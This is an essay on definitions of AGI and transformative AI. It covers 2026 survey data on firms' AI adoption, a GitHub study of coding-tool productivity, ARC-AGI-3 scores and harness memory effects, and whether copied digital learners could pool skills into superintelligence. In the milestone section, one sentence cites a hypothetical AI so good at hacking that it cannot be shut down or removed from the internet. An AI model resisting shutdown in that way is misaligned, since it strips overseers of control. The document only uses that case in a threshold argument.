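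The virtual professional gives forecasters something to look for in advance, but its usefulness as a sign of transformative AI depends on the prediction that an unlimited supply of cheap remote workers would make the economy grow ten times as fast. If that prediction is wrong, someone could build a virtual professional without achieving transformative AI.

### Transformation without generality, and generality without transformation

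Karnofsky suggested that AI might greatly speed up progress in a few important areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere. For example, a system that worked only in materials science might transform the world economy if it found a way to make solar panels and batteries at a hundredth of their present price.

OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, can search the web and use other software as it reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent version that always finds the right page and can download and run any program it needs. It could play chess at a superhuman level by downloading a chess program. They think it would arguably be an AGI under definitions that require outperforming people at a wide variety of tasks. But they expect it would fail badly at many real tasks and, without further scientific advances, would still lack continual learning. Employers could subscribe on the day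 of its release and still find only limited uses for it until other companies had built products around it.

Discussions of AGI often mix the two ideas. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about a panel whose moderator had defined AGI in a very extreme way. Some people there expected AI within five years that could do everything the best human experts can do, but also expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When she asked about this, they quickly backed off and said we more or less already have AGI. Their mild forecast for jobs may have made sense for the products they had in mind, but it was hard to reconcile with the definition they had accepted.

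### The case that AGI is no milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would not be a milestone even if everyone agreed on a definition. They compare it with the atomic bomb, the usual model for a race towards a decisive technology. They think AGI lacks the two properties that made the bomb a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project: nobody could doubt whether it had exploded, and it affected the war and then world politics almost at once.

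Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no observable crossing point because no particular level of capability has special significance. If AGI were as momentous as people suppose, they write, its arrival should be obvious. The economist Tyler Cowen said that he knew AGI when he saw it and had seen it in o3, while Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, called the model a "jagged AGI". But a gradual change can still matter, as industrialization did to people in Britain, even though nobody can name the day the country became industrial. The lack of a clear crossing point is a much bigger problem for a contract or a law that takes effect when someone builds AGI.

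Their second claim is that even an undisputed AGI would have no immediate effect on the economy. Companies would first have to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments would have to decide how to regulate it. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread in this way. In the meantime, workers would move to tasks that AI had not yet automated, so even a system that met the OpenAI charter's definition need not cause sudden mass unemployment.

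For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. They think the knowledge of how to develop AI cannot stay secret because hundreds of thousands of people have it, most of them outside government laboratories. Other countries would soon have similar models, and any advantage would depend on how well each country used them.

They also argue that people who worry about AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power depends on its position in the world. An excellent trading program with no brokerage account cannot move a market. They reject the idea that AI development has a critical point after which people could no longer stay in control, because people decide what access to give a system at every level of capability.

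This is persuasive for abilities such as medical diagnosis, which give a system no extra access to anything, but weaker for abilities that let a system gain access. AISafety.info gives the example of an AI that is so good at hacking that it is practically impossible to shut down or remove from the internet. Such a system would not have to be an AGI, so the example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI is the wrong threshold, but it also suggests that some narrower capabilities could mark dangerous thresholds.

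The underlying problem, they write, is that people care about AGI for its presumed effects but have to define it by properties of the system. Those properties are only weakly linked to the effects, and the link depends on how society uses the technology. They conclude that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect, so a company's announcement that it has built one should not change what anyone does. Karnofsky responded to the same problem by putting the effect in his definition. His short definition therefore has the same limitation, because historians could apply it far more confidently than people living at the time.

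### More specific goals and more specific dangers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a research goal and describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. A shared word makes researchers seem to agree on a goal when they do not. Vague terms also encourage bad science, because researchers can wait until after an experiment to decide what the result is evidence of. One of their examples is a claim that a model shows "imagination" because it can link an object to its wider visual context. Definitions that look purely technical hide political and ethical choices about which abilities are worth having. Goals can win support through money and luck even when they have little merit. Developers can use a system's generality to postpone deciding what it is for. The last trap, "Normalized Exclusion", is the field's exclusion of certain people and disciplines.

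More precise definitions would answer part of this criticism. A paper that specifies its tasks and pass mark, as several now do, makes its results much harder to reinterpret. But the objections about values and money would remain, since a precise definition can still measure the wrong thing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of ARC, Chollet's set of puzzles, because it has become another benchmark on which laboratories compete for publicity. They would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific goals, pursue several approaches to each, and involve more communities in choosing them. If the field needs a unifying aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting people, though this would be even harder to measure than AGI.

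Governments need national security terms that let them act before anything has gone wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its argument on superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and on a list of specific dangers. Its summary and its account of the threats do not use AGI as a threshold. The dangers include AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons, a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, and a "transparent ocean" in which AI reveals the location of nuclear submarines. A government can test for some of these without deciding whether a system is generally intelligent. For example, it can measure how much a model helps a novice with a laboratory procedure relevant to a weapon.

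Hendrycks still used the term AGI, and later in 2025 he led the group that defined it by scores in ten domains. The two projects have different purposes. A score of 57 per cent summarises progress over many abilities, but an official cannot tell from it whether the model can design a virus.

Both pairs of terms still have to be usable in policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* mainly proposes deterrence, in which countries sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving one state control over the others. Countries would have to act on signs such as the size of a data centre, because it would be too late by the time they had proof of superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the advantage a country would have if it alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors' advantage over the Aztecs. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think comparing AI to nuclear weapons reliably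 produces bad predictions and bad policy.

Part of this disagreement is about who has to cooperate for AI to have an effect. A hospital benefits from an AI only after doctors, insurers and regulators accept it, which can take years, but an attacker who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers doesn't need anyone's acceptance. Slow adoption is therefore much better evidence against sudden prosperity than against sudden harm.

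### What firms and developers reported in 2026

The best figures on adoption in the United States come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which collects data from a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and the figure for the period ending 3 May was 19.8 per cent. Use was 39.7 per cent in the information sector, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and around 14 per cent in retail. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

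These figures are not comparable with those from before November 2025, because the survey previously covered only AI used in producing goods or services and now covers AI used in any business function. The survey counts a two-person bakery and a large bank as one firm each. Weighting firms by employment, as *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) does, raises the adoption rate for November to January from 18 to 32 per cent. But 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the survey covers.

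Surveys of other groups give very different rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18 per cent with a survey of individuals in which about 41 per cent reported using generative AI for work. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports a rate of 86 per cent among graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. These graduates are not typical of small firms, and only 15 per cent of them had fully integrated AI into their core operations. A single figure for "AI adoption" therefore means very little unless we know who answered and what counted as use.

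An organisation can also use AI without benefiting much from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said that their organisation regularly used AI, and 80 per cent of those who used it in their own work said it had made them more productive. But only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as the year before. Around 6 per cent described AI's impact as significant and attributed at least 5 per cent of earnings to it.

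IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the sample came from 97 countries and that 36 per cent of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. That helps to explain why use was so much higher than in the Census survey. The answers are respondents' own estimates. The share of companies in a group can also stay flat while their gains grow, since a company whose gain rose from 1 to 4 per cent of earnings would be in the same group both years. Some effects may not show up in earnings at all. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

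A survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia included a direct question about productivity, which avoids the problem with profits. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that 69 per cent of the firms used AI and 89 per cent saw no effect on productivity from 2023 to 2025. Sixty per cent also expected no effect over the following three years.

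Software development is a better place to look for large effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that take a task and work alone. The study matches each adopter with a similar developer who was active in the same week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-adopters from the same year would have been misleading, because some of the non-adopters were probably using AI privately.

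The table shows the change in each kind of activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a set of changes submitted for others to review, and a release is a version ready for users.

| Activity | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
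| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. These figures add together effects on different groups of developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025, so they do not track a single group. To test whether people simply adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by about 23 per cent, far less than the 109 per cent for agents that work alongside developers.

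They explain the shrinking effect by weak links, the human work at each stage that AI has not speeded up. Their model combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, and human effort unchanged, the formula is

Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where X is the growth in the previous stage's output and Y the growth in this one's, both as multiples of the starting level. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts that the number of files changed would then grow 1.54 times, and the measured figure was 1.51. However large X becomes, Y cannot exceed about 1.59. If we apply the formula at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, an unlimited supply of code raises releases by only about 9 per cent. Agents did better than this because they also took over some of the later work. Demirer and colleagues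 call the model highly stylised and treat its values as suggestive.

They found even less effect on users. From mid-2025, new apps became more common in three of four large app marketplaces, though only slightly in one of the three. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) suggests that even the growth in releases may have other causes. Software packages created after ChatGPT had 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those created in 2014, but the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools.

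The GitHub study omits software that companies write for their own use, which would never appear in an app store. This omission could be large. In the McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI agents.

### Tools compared with workers

A supporter of AGI as a milestone could accept all of this evidence and reply that it concerns tools. A firm that buys a tool has to work out where it fits, change its procedures and train people to use it. Electricity, for example, spread slowly partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors. When a firm hires a person, the new employee does most of the adapting. A system that could learn a job as a recruit does would fit into an existing vacancy and could use the accounts, manuals and managers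 that the firm already has.

The 0.25 in the weak-link formula represents human effort that stays the same. A system that could also review code, fix the faults and publish the result would increase that input too, and if both inputs grew tenfold, so would the output. No system on sale does all of this, so slow diffusion up to 2026 is not evidence of how quickly such systems would spread.

This reply probably underestimates the remaining obstacles. Employers do not let a new recruit sign contracts or treat patients without licences, references and someone to hold responsible, and they would need equivalents for an AI. Adding workers does not create more customers, as the unused apps suggest. Much work is also physical. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a language model to classify the tasks in American occupations and found that people could do about 34 per cent of them remotely.

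Demirer and colleagues cite a formula by the economist Charles Jones for the limit this could impose. If AI fully automates tasks that account for a share s of spending, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its former level, assuming that other tasks are only a limited substitute for them. With s = 0.34, the limit is about 1.52, which equals 14 years of growth at 3 per cent. That gain would happen only once, and it falls well short of an economy that keeps doubling every two and a half years. However, the share of tasks is only a rough guide to the share of spending, and the calculation leaves out new inventions. If virtual professionals designed good robots, physical tasks would no longer limit output.

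One measure that could help decide between the two views is the share of the increase in coding that reaches users. With autocomplete, the percentage rise in releases was 28 per cent of the percentage rise in commits. With agents that work alongside the developer, it was 19 per cent, although releases rose twice as much as with autocomplete. If systems start to act like workers, this share should climb towards 100 per cent. If it stays low while the systems keep improving, institutions and customers are the bottleneck.

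A direct experiment would be more informative. A large employer could fill some vacancies with an AI system and others with people, give both the same induction, and record how many weeks each took to reach a normal standard and how much supervision each needed. The diffusion view predicts that the system would need months of special engineering, and the worker view that it would need little more than the recruits did. Developers' records could show whether this was happening more widely. In an interview with Allwork.Space, an Anthropic economist described tracking how often people use the company's Claude models to automate tasks central to an occupation. Data entry already has high exposure by this measure. A microbiologist can hand over data analysis to AI but still has to collect samples in person.

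Another test would be whether small firms begin to catch up with large ones in using AI. Small firms rarely have specialists who can build AI into their operations, which may be one reason they use less of it, but they hire people all the time. If AI systems become something a firm can hire, the gap should begin to narrow. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the Census results up to 9 August 2026, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using AI.

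## How well current systems learn

The better an AI system learns unfamiliar work, the more easily an employer could treat it as a recruit. When a model solves a new kind of problem, it may be learning on the spot, or its developer may have trained it on so many related problems that there was little left to learn. Outsiders struggle to tell which because developers publish little about their training data. Chollet designed the ARC tests, now known as ARC-AGI, to distinguish the two. In the six months to September 2026, the best score on the third version rose from below 1 per cent to between 63 and nearly 100 per cent, depending on how much of its own reasoning the model could keep.

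### Why the puzzles became games

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, from 2019, has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and too few examples for statistical pattern-matching. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes how scores improved. The 2020 competition winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the top score was 53.5 per cent, achieved with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on a puzzle's examples before the model answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made large gains by reasoning at length before answering.

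The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the first set. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first set and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The foundation doubts that such scores reflect learning alone. A developer can have a model write similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any private puzzle will resemble something the model has practised. The foundation saw a hint of this when testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and its reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt neither named the test nor explained the colour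 code. Its training had evidently included a good deal of ARC material, but this doesn't show how much that material contributed to its score.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They omit what the keys do and what counts as winning, so the player has to work out the rules by experiment, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also ran programs that pressed random keys for a million steps, to check that a player could not beat any level after the first by luck.

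Each game has several levels. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual approach to the games, explains that the levels share underlying mechanics but add new objects and constraints. For example, a player who has forgotten by level four what the blue blocks did on level two has to find out again. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder, and the designers made them different from the public ones so that practice on those would help less.

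### How the score works

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. An action is any move that affects the game, so the count includes both exploring and carrying out a plan, but not the thinking in between. For each level, the score is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline, the median among first-time players who completed that level. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the score for a game is the weighted average. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. (The paper's printed formula squares the maximum too, but its text gives 115 per cent as the limit.)

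A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent for the level. The testers normally stop a run at five times the human median, so a completed level earns at least about 4 per cent. In a game with five levels, a system that finishes the first three at human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. A system that finishes all five but takes about 1.6 times as many actions as people also scores about 40 per cent, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a system got stuck or was slow.

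The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games, played in a San Francisco test centre by members of the public who were paid about $130 a session plus $5 for each game solved. Players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of fourteen solved another.

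The newsletter writer Alberto said in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90 per cent, but OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent. The forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and less than 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. The complaint is partly fair, because the human baseline ignores everyone who got stuck. But the models of March 2026 scored far below even an average player.

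The table gives scores on the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The foundation uses the same basic software to test every company's models.

| Model | Tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 7.8% |
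| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% |

### What the model could remember

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same games with a different harness, the software that passes information to a model, carries out its replies and selects its next input. A model with frozen parameters can learn a game only through its context, so the harness largely determines what information the model can retain.

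OpenAI had studied this effect in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official harness that made learning harder. The model writes private reasoning before each move, but the harness discarded it after the move, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 frames. Some levels take a person about 50 moves, so a model could lose its first observations before finishing one.

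OpenAI then ran the public games with its own settings, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction, summarising older material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. Its parameters were the same in both tests. OpenAI found that the model no longer had to work out the game again on every move when it could use its earlier reasoning.

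ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison on the semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form the testers cannot read, and uses compaction. Each row below is a setting for how much Astra reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
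|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures also used different levels of reasoning effort, but effort makes little difference in the adapter, where every score is above 96 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter, which lets the model use memory instead of repeating its reasoning, also used 49 per cent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast on the runs that both harnesses solved.

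If the learner is only the stored parameters, it learned nothing in either test, because the parameters never changed. If the learner is the model plus its record of the game, the test with the adapter measures a more complete learner. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, partly because the human brain also consists of connected modules. They admit that this can be like calling a person more intelligent because they were given a calculator. That comparison fits a harness that supplies extra tools much better than one that lets a model remember its recent thinking, as every human player could.

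Chollet rejects harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's settings meet that condition, since the company uses them in its own products. Even so, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it still publishes both results.

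The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models or with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The 99.9 per cent figure is closer to what a customer would get, and better shows whether Astra can learn such a game. Comparing the 99.9 with the 7.8, as much of the launch coverage did, mixes the effect of a new model with that of a better memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a related criticism, that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation and on software closed to rival developers. Those advantages would explain Astra's lead over those rivals better than its ability to work out private games.

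### When the harness does the learning

Some harnesses supply much more than memory. Researchers at Duke University built one with only a few public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another public game, but on a third game the model scored 0 with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as evidence that human designers had built part of the solution into the harness. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public set by replaying games played by humans.

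Scores on ARC-AGI-3's public games are weak evidence about a model when it uses a special harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one such harness, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write a program that imitates the game, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and then plan inside the program. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, another Anthropic model, scored about 99 per cent, without changes to the models' parameters. These are the team's own figures, and the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which a first-time human player could not do. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reports 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in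 its own harness, compared with the official 30.16 per cent.

Tools and storage alone do not produce such results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May 2026 test in which OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code tools, scored 5.2 per cent on the public games. Success seems to depend on whether the model records the right things and checks them.

Karten's *Continual Harness* builds such checks into the memory. Each entry has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule that play has repeatedly confirmed). A separate process revises the system at regular intervals and whenever the player loses or completes a level. Without ratings, a wrong guess from the first few moves can sit in the notes beside established facts and mislead the model for the rest of the game, because a system that depends on its notes has no other memory to check them against.

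### Notes that outlast the game

Notes can also carry knowledge from one model to another. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, had GPT-5.6 write down what it learned from the public games and gave the notes to a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Agno reports that the smaller model scored 37.33 without the notes and 96.42 with them, and that its output per game fell from about 195,000 tokens to 65,000.

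This result supports using external memory as a substitute for continual learning. A company could have one expensive model study a hard procedure and many cheap ones follow its notes. But notes about a game's rules, like a walkthrough, help a player finish that game without making the player better at learning games. To show that notes improve learning, Agno would have to give the small model notes from ten games and measure how many actions it needed on an eleventh.

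ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game the model invented a shorthand, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. Such short notes work because the games are deterministic, so a few exact rules can describe everything that matters, which is seldom true of a workplace.

In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a navigation program, then added separate programs for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go. Such programs can preserve skills as well as facts, and a later copy of the model could use them without practising. The PRO-LONG results are for Astra with its tools, but the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

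### Learning by changing the parameters

The alternative to notes is to keep adjusting the parameters during use. The difficulty is forgetting, which a model with just two parameters is enough to show. Suppose its output is

a × x + b × y,

and it starts with a = 1 and b = 1. It has learned an old task on which the inputs x = 1 and y = 1 should produce 2. A new task requires an output of 3 when x = 1 and y = 0. Training on the new task alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b has no effect when y is 0. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

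The model could have learned both skills, since a = 3 and b = −1 gives the right answer to each. Training missed that solution because it reduced only the error on the new task. Large models have billions of parameters and far more room for separate skills, but the same kind of interference can occur whenever two skills share parameters. Training on old and new examples together would find the joint solution. To do this throughout a system's working life, someone has to store suitable old examples and pay to train on them again, and a hospital or bank may not allow its records to be stored for that purpose.

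Test-time training avoids the problem by adjusting the model's parameters for one puzzle at a time. The team that won the 2025 competition combined it with artificial practice puzzles to score 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. Such a solver can discard each set of changes after answering, so its score is evidence that adjusting parameters can help with a new rule, but it doesn't test whether the model could still apply that rule after learning a hundred others.

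A system that changes its parameters does not necessarily learn efficiently. A small neural network using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, won a 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3. The network predicted which actions would change the picture, and it completed 18 levels. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes this as an informed search that tried as many actions as possible to find a winning combination.

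None of these tests covers a job. People who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game took a median of 8.1 minutes, so the games test whether a player can remember and apply something over minutes. The memory domain in Hendrycks's score covers days or weeks, and the stream of puzzles proposed in *Continual-ARC* would test whether a system keeps one skill while it learns others. Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent don't measure either of these abilities.

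### How much practice people and models need

ARC-AGI-3 allows a direct comparison of people and machines on tasks that are new to both. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, which represents a typical successful person, on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's testers found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

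Thinking between moves is also a kind of practice. Astra can consider hundreds of possibilities before each move without lowering its score, while a human player who stops to think uses up a limited session. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human players around $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus for a success. That difference would matter to a company choosing between the two, but it is weak evidence of which needed more experience of the game.

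The action count also omits each player's prior knowledge and experience, which Chollet's formula would include. Astra may have needed fewer moves because it learns better or because it had already practised on thousands of similar games, and the count can't show which.

The way a test presents its tasks can also favour people or models. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and people's advantage over models did not reappear. Part of the human lead in the original games may therefore have come from seeing shapes and movement in a grid. The text games were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. The foundation maintains that perception was not holding models back, and cites the 97.1 per cent that Opus 4.6 reached with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model run code on past frames, which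 may have helped it with perception.

### A general learner or a well-trained puzzle player?

On one reading, in-context learning with enough memory is already the meta-skill of learning. Astra played games that the foundation had kept private, found their rules without instructions and used fewer actions than most people who completed them. Memorised answers probably can't explain this. The harness comparison also supports this reading, because the model did much better with the same parameters once it could remember its own reasoning. If so, poor learning in other settings may also come partly from poor memory, which engineers can improve without a new way of training.

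On the other reading, Astra has a very wide set of trained skills, including working out puzzle games, but retains and transfers too little of what it learns to count as a general learner. The best evidence for this concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic built after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Anthropic could therefore have trained it on similar games, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on those puzzles than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect this pattern from training on a particular type of puzzle, but a small private test of one model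 cannot establish the cause, and Astra may be different.

The two readings differ less than they appear to. Schools also train pupils to approach unfamiliar problems, and that training does not mean the pupils cannot learn. The important question is how far the training generalizes. Astra's results are strong evidence of learning within a short, closed game, but much weaker evidence about bookkeeping or nursing, where goals can conflict and feedback may take weeks. ARC Prize says that games with fixed mechanics do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not call Astra an AGI.

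A test of transfer could provide evidence against the first reading. Examiners would invent a kind of task that no developer had prepared for, such as running a simulated business under strange laws, and give Astra the same memory it had in the adapter. If ordinary people learned the task in an afternoon and Astra needed many times as much practice, its success on ARC-AGI-3 would look like skill at one class of puzzle. If people and Astra failed equally, the test would show very little, so the examiners would first have to find tasks that people can learn.

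The second reading would be doubtful if a system with frozen parameters kept getting better at a job by using its notes. To test this, an employer could run two copies for six months, one that kept all its notes and one that started afresh each Monday, and then give both an assignment that neither had seen. If the copy with notes learned the new assignment faster, and its advantage grew as quickly as that of human recruits, it would be retaining and transferring what it learned, even with frozen parameters. If it remembered old assignments perfectly but did no better than a beginner on each new one, the notes would be little more than a record of past work.

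The rate of improvement could matter more than the starting point. Suppose Astra needs 48 actions to learn each new game, while people need 100 for their first and then 10 per cent fewer for each game than for the one before. People would need slightly fewer actions than Astra by the eighth game and about half as many by the fourteenth. Participants in the foundation's study attempted about nine games in a session, so its records may already show whether people improve from one game to the next. Running Astra through the same games in the same order, with and without its notes from earlier games, would show whether it also improves.

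## From a human-level learner to superintelligence

A system that kept what it learned and improved at a job as quickly as a human recruit would meet Altman's 2022 definition of AGI. It could still be far from superintelligence in Google DeepMind's sense, which requires outperforming large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. One employee who learns at a normal speed can't outperform an aerospace company. But anyone with enough computers could copy the system, which isn't possible with an employee.

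### What a digital learner has that a person lacks

Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. The operator of a software system can copy its memory along with the program. If a system has spent two years learning to give tax advice, every copy starts with that experience. Genewein and colleagues call this lossless replication. It also lets an operator save a system, pause it and restore it later.

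Better hardware could also make a system faster. It might do two years' reading in ten weeks, but it could not speed up two years of dealing with customers in the same way, because the customers would still take their usual time to reply.

Copies can also share experience. People do this through speech and writing, which lose much of the detail. A digital system can store everything it saw and did, and other copies can train on the record. Genewein and colleagues warn that observing someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them. If a mechanic replaces a pump because it rattles, but the record has no sound, a copy trained on that record might learn to replace pumps at random.

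Merging the copies' parameters is hard for the same reason that new training can damage old skills. In the earlier model, the output is a × x + b × y, and a and b both start at 1. One copy is trained to output 3 when x = 1 and y = 0, which changes its a to 3. Another is trained to output 8 when x = 1 and y = 1, which changes both its parameters to 4. Averaging the two copies gives a = 3.5 and b = 2.5, and the merged model outputs 3.5 and 6. Adding both sets of changes to the original gives a = 6 and b = 4, and the outputs are 6 and 10. Both methods get both tasks wrong. Training one model on both copies' examples would find the values that get both right, a = 3 and b = 5. Copies can avoid much of this problem by constantly exchanging small updates, as the chips in a large training run do, but copies that spent two years apart would probably have to pool their records and retrain.

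### Superintelligence by pooling

In his interview with Sutskever, Patel argued that these advantages might be enough on their own to produce superintelligence. He imagined a company putting copies of one model into jobs throughout the economy. Each copy would learn its job as a person would, but the company could then combine what all the copies had learned, which people cannot do with their minds. The resulting model could do every job and, Patel said, "functionally becomes superintelligent" even if no copy ever does AI research.

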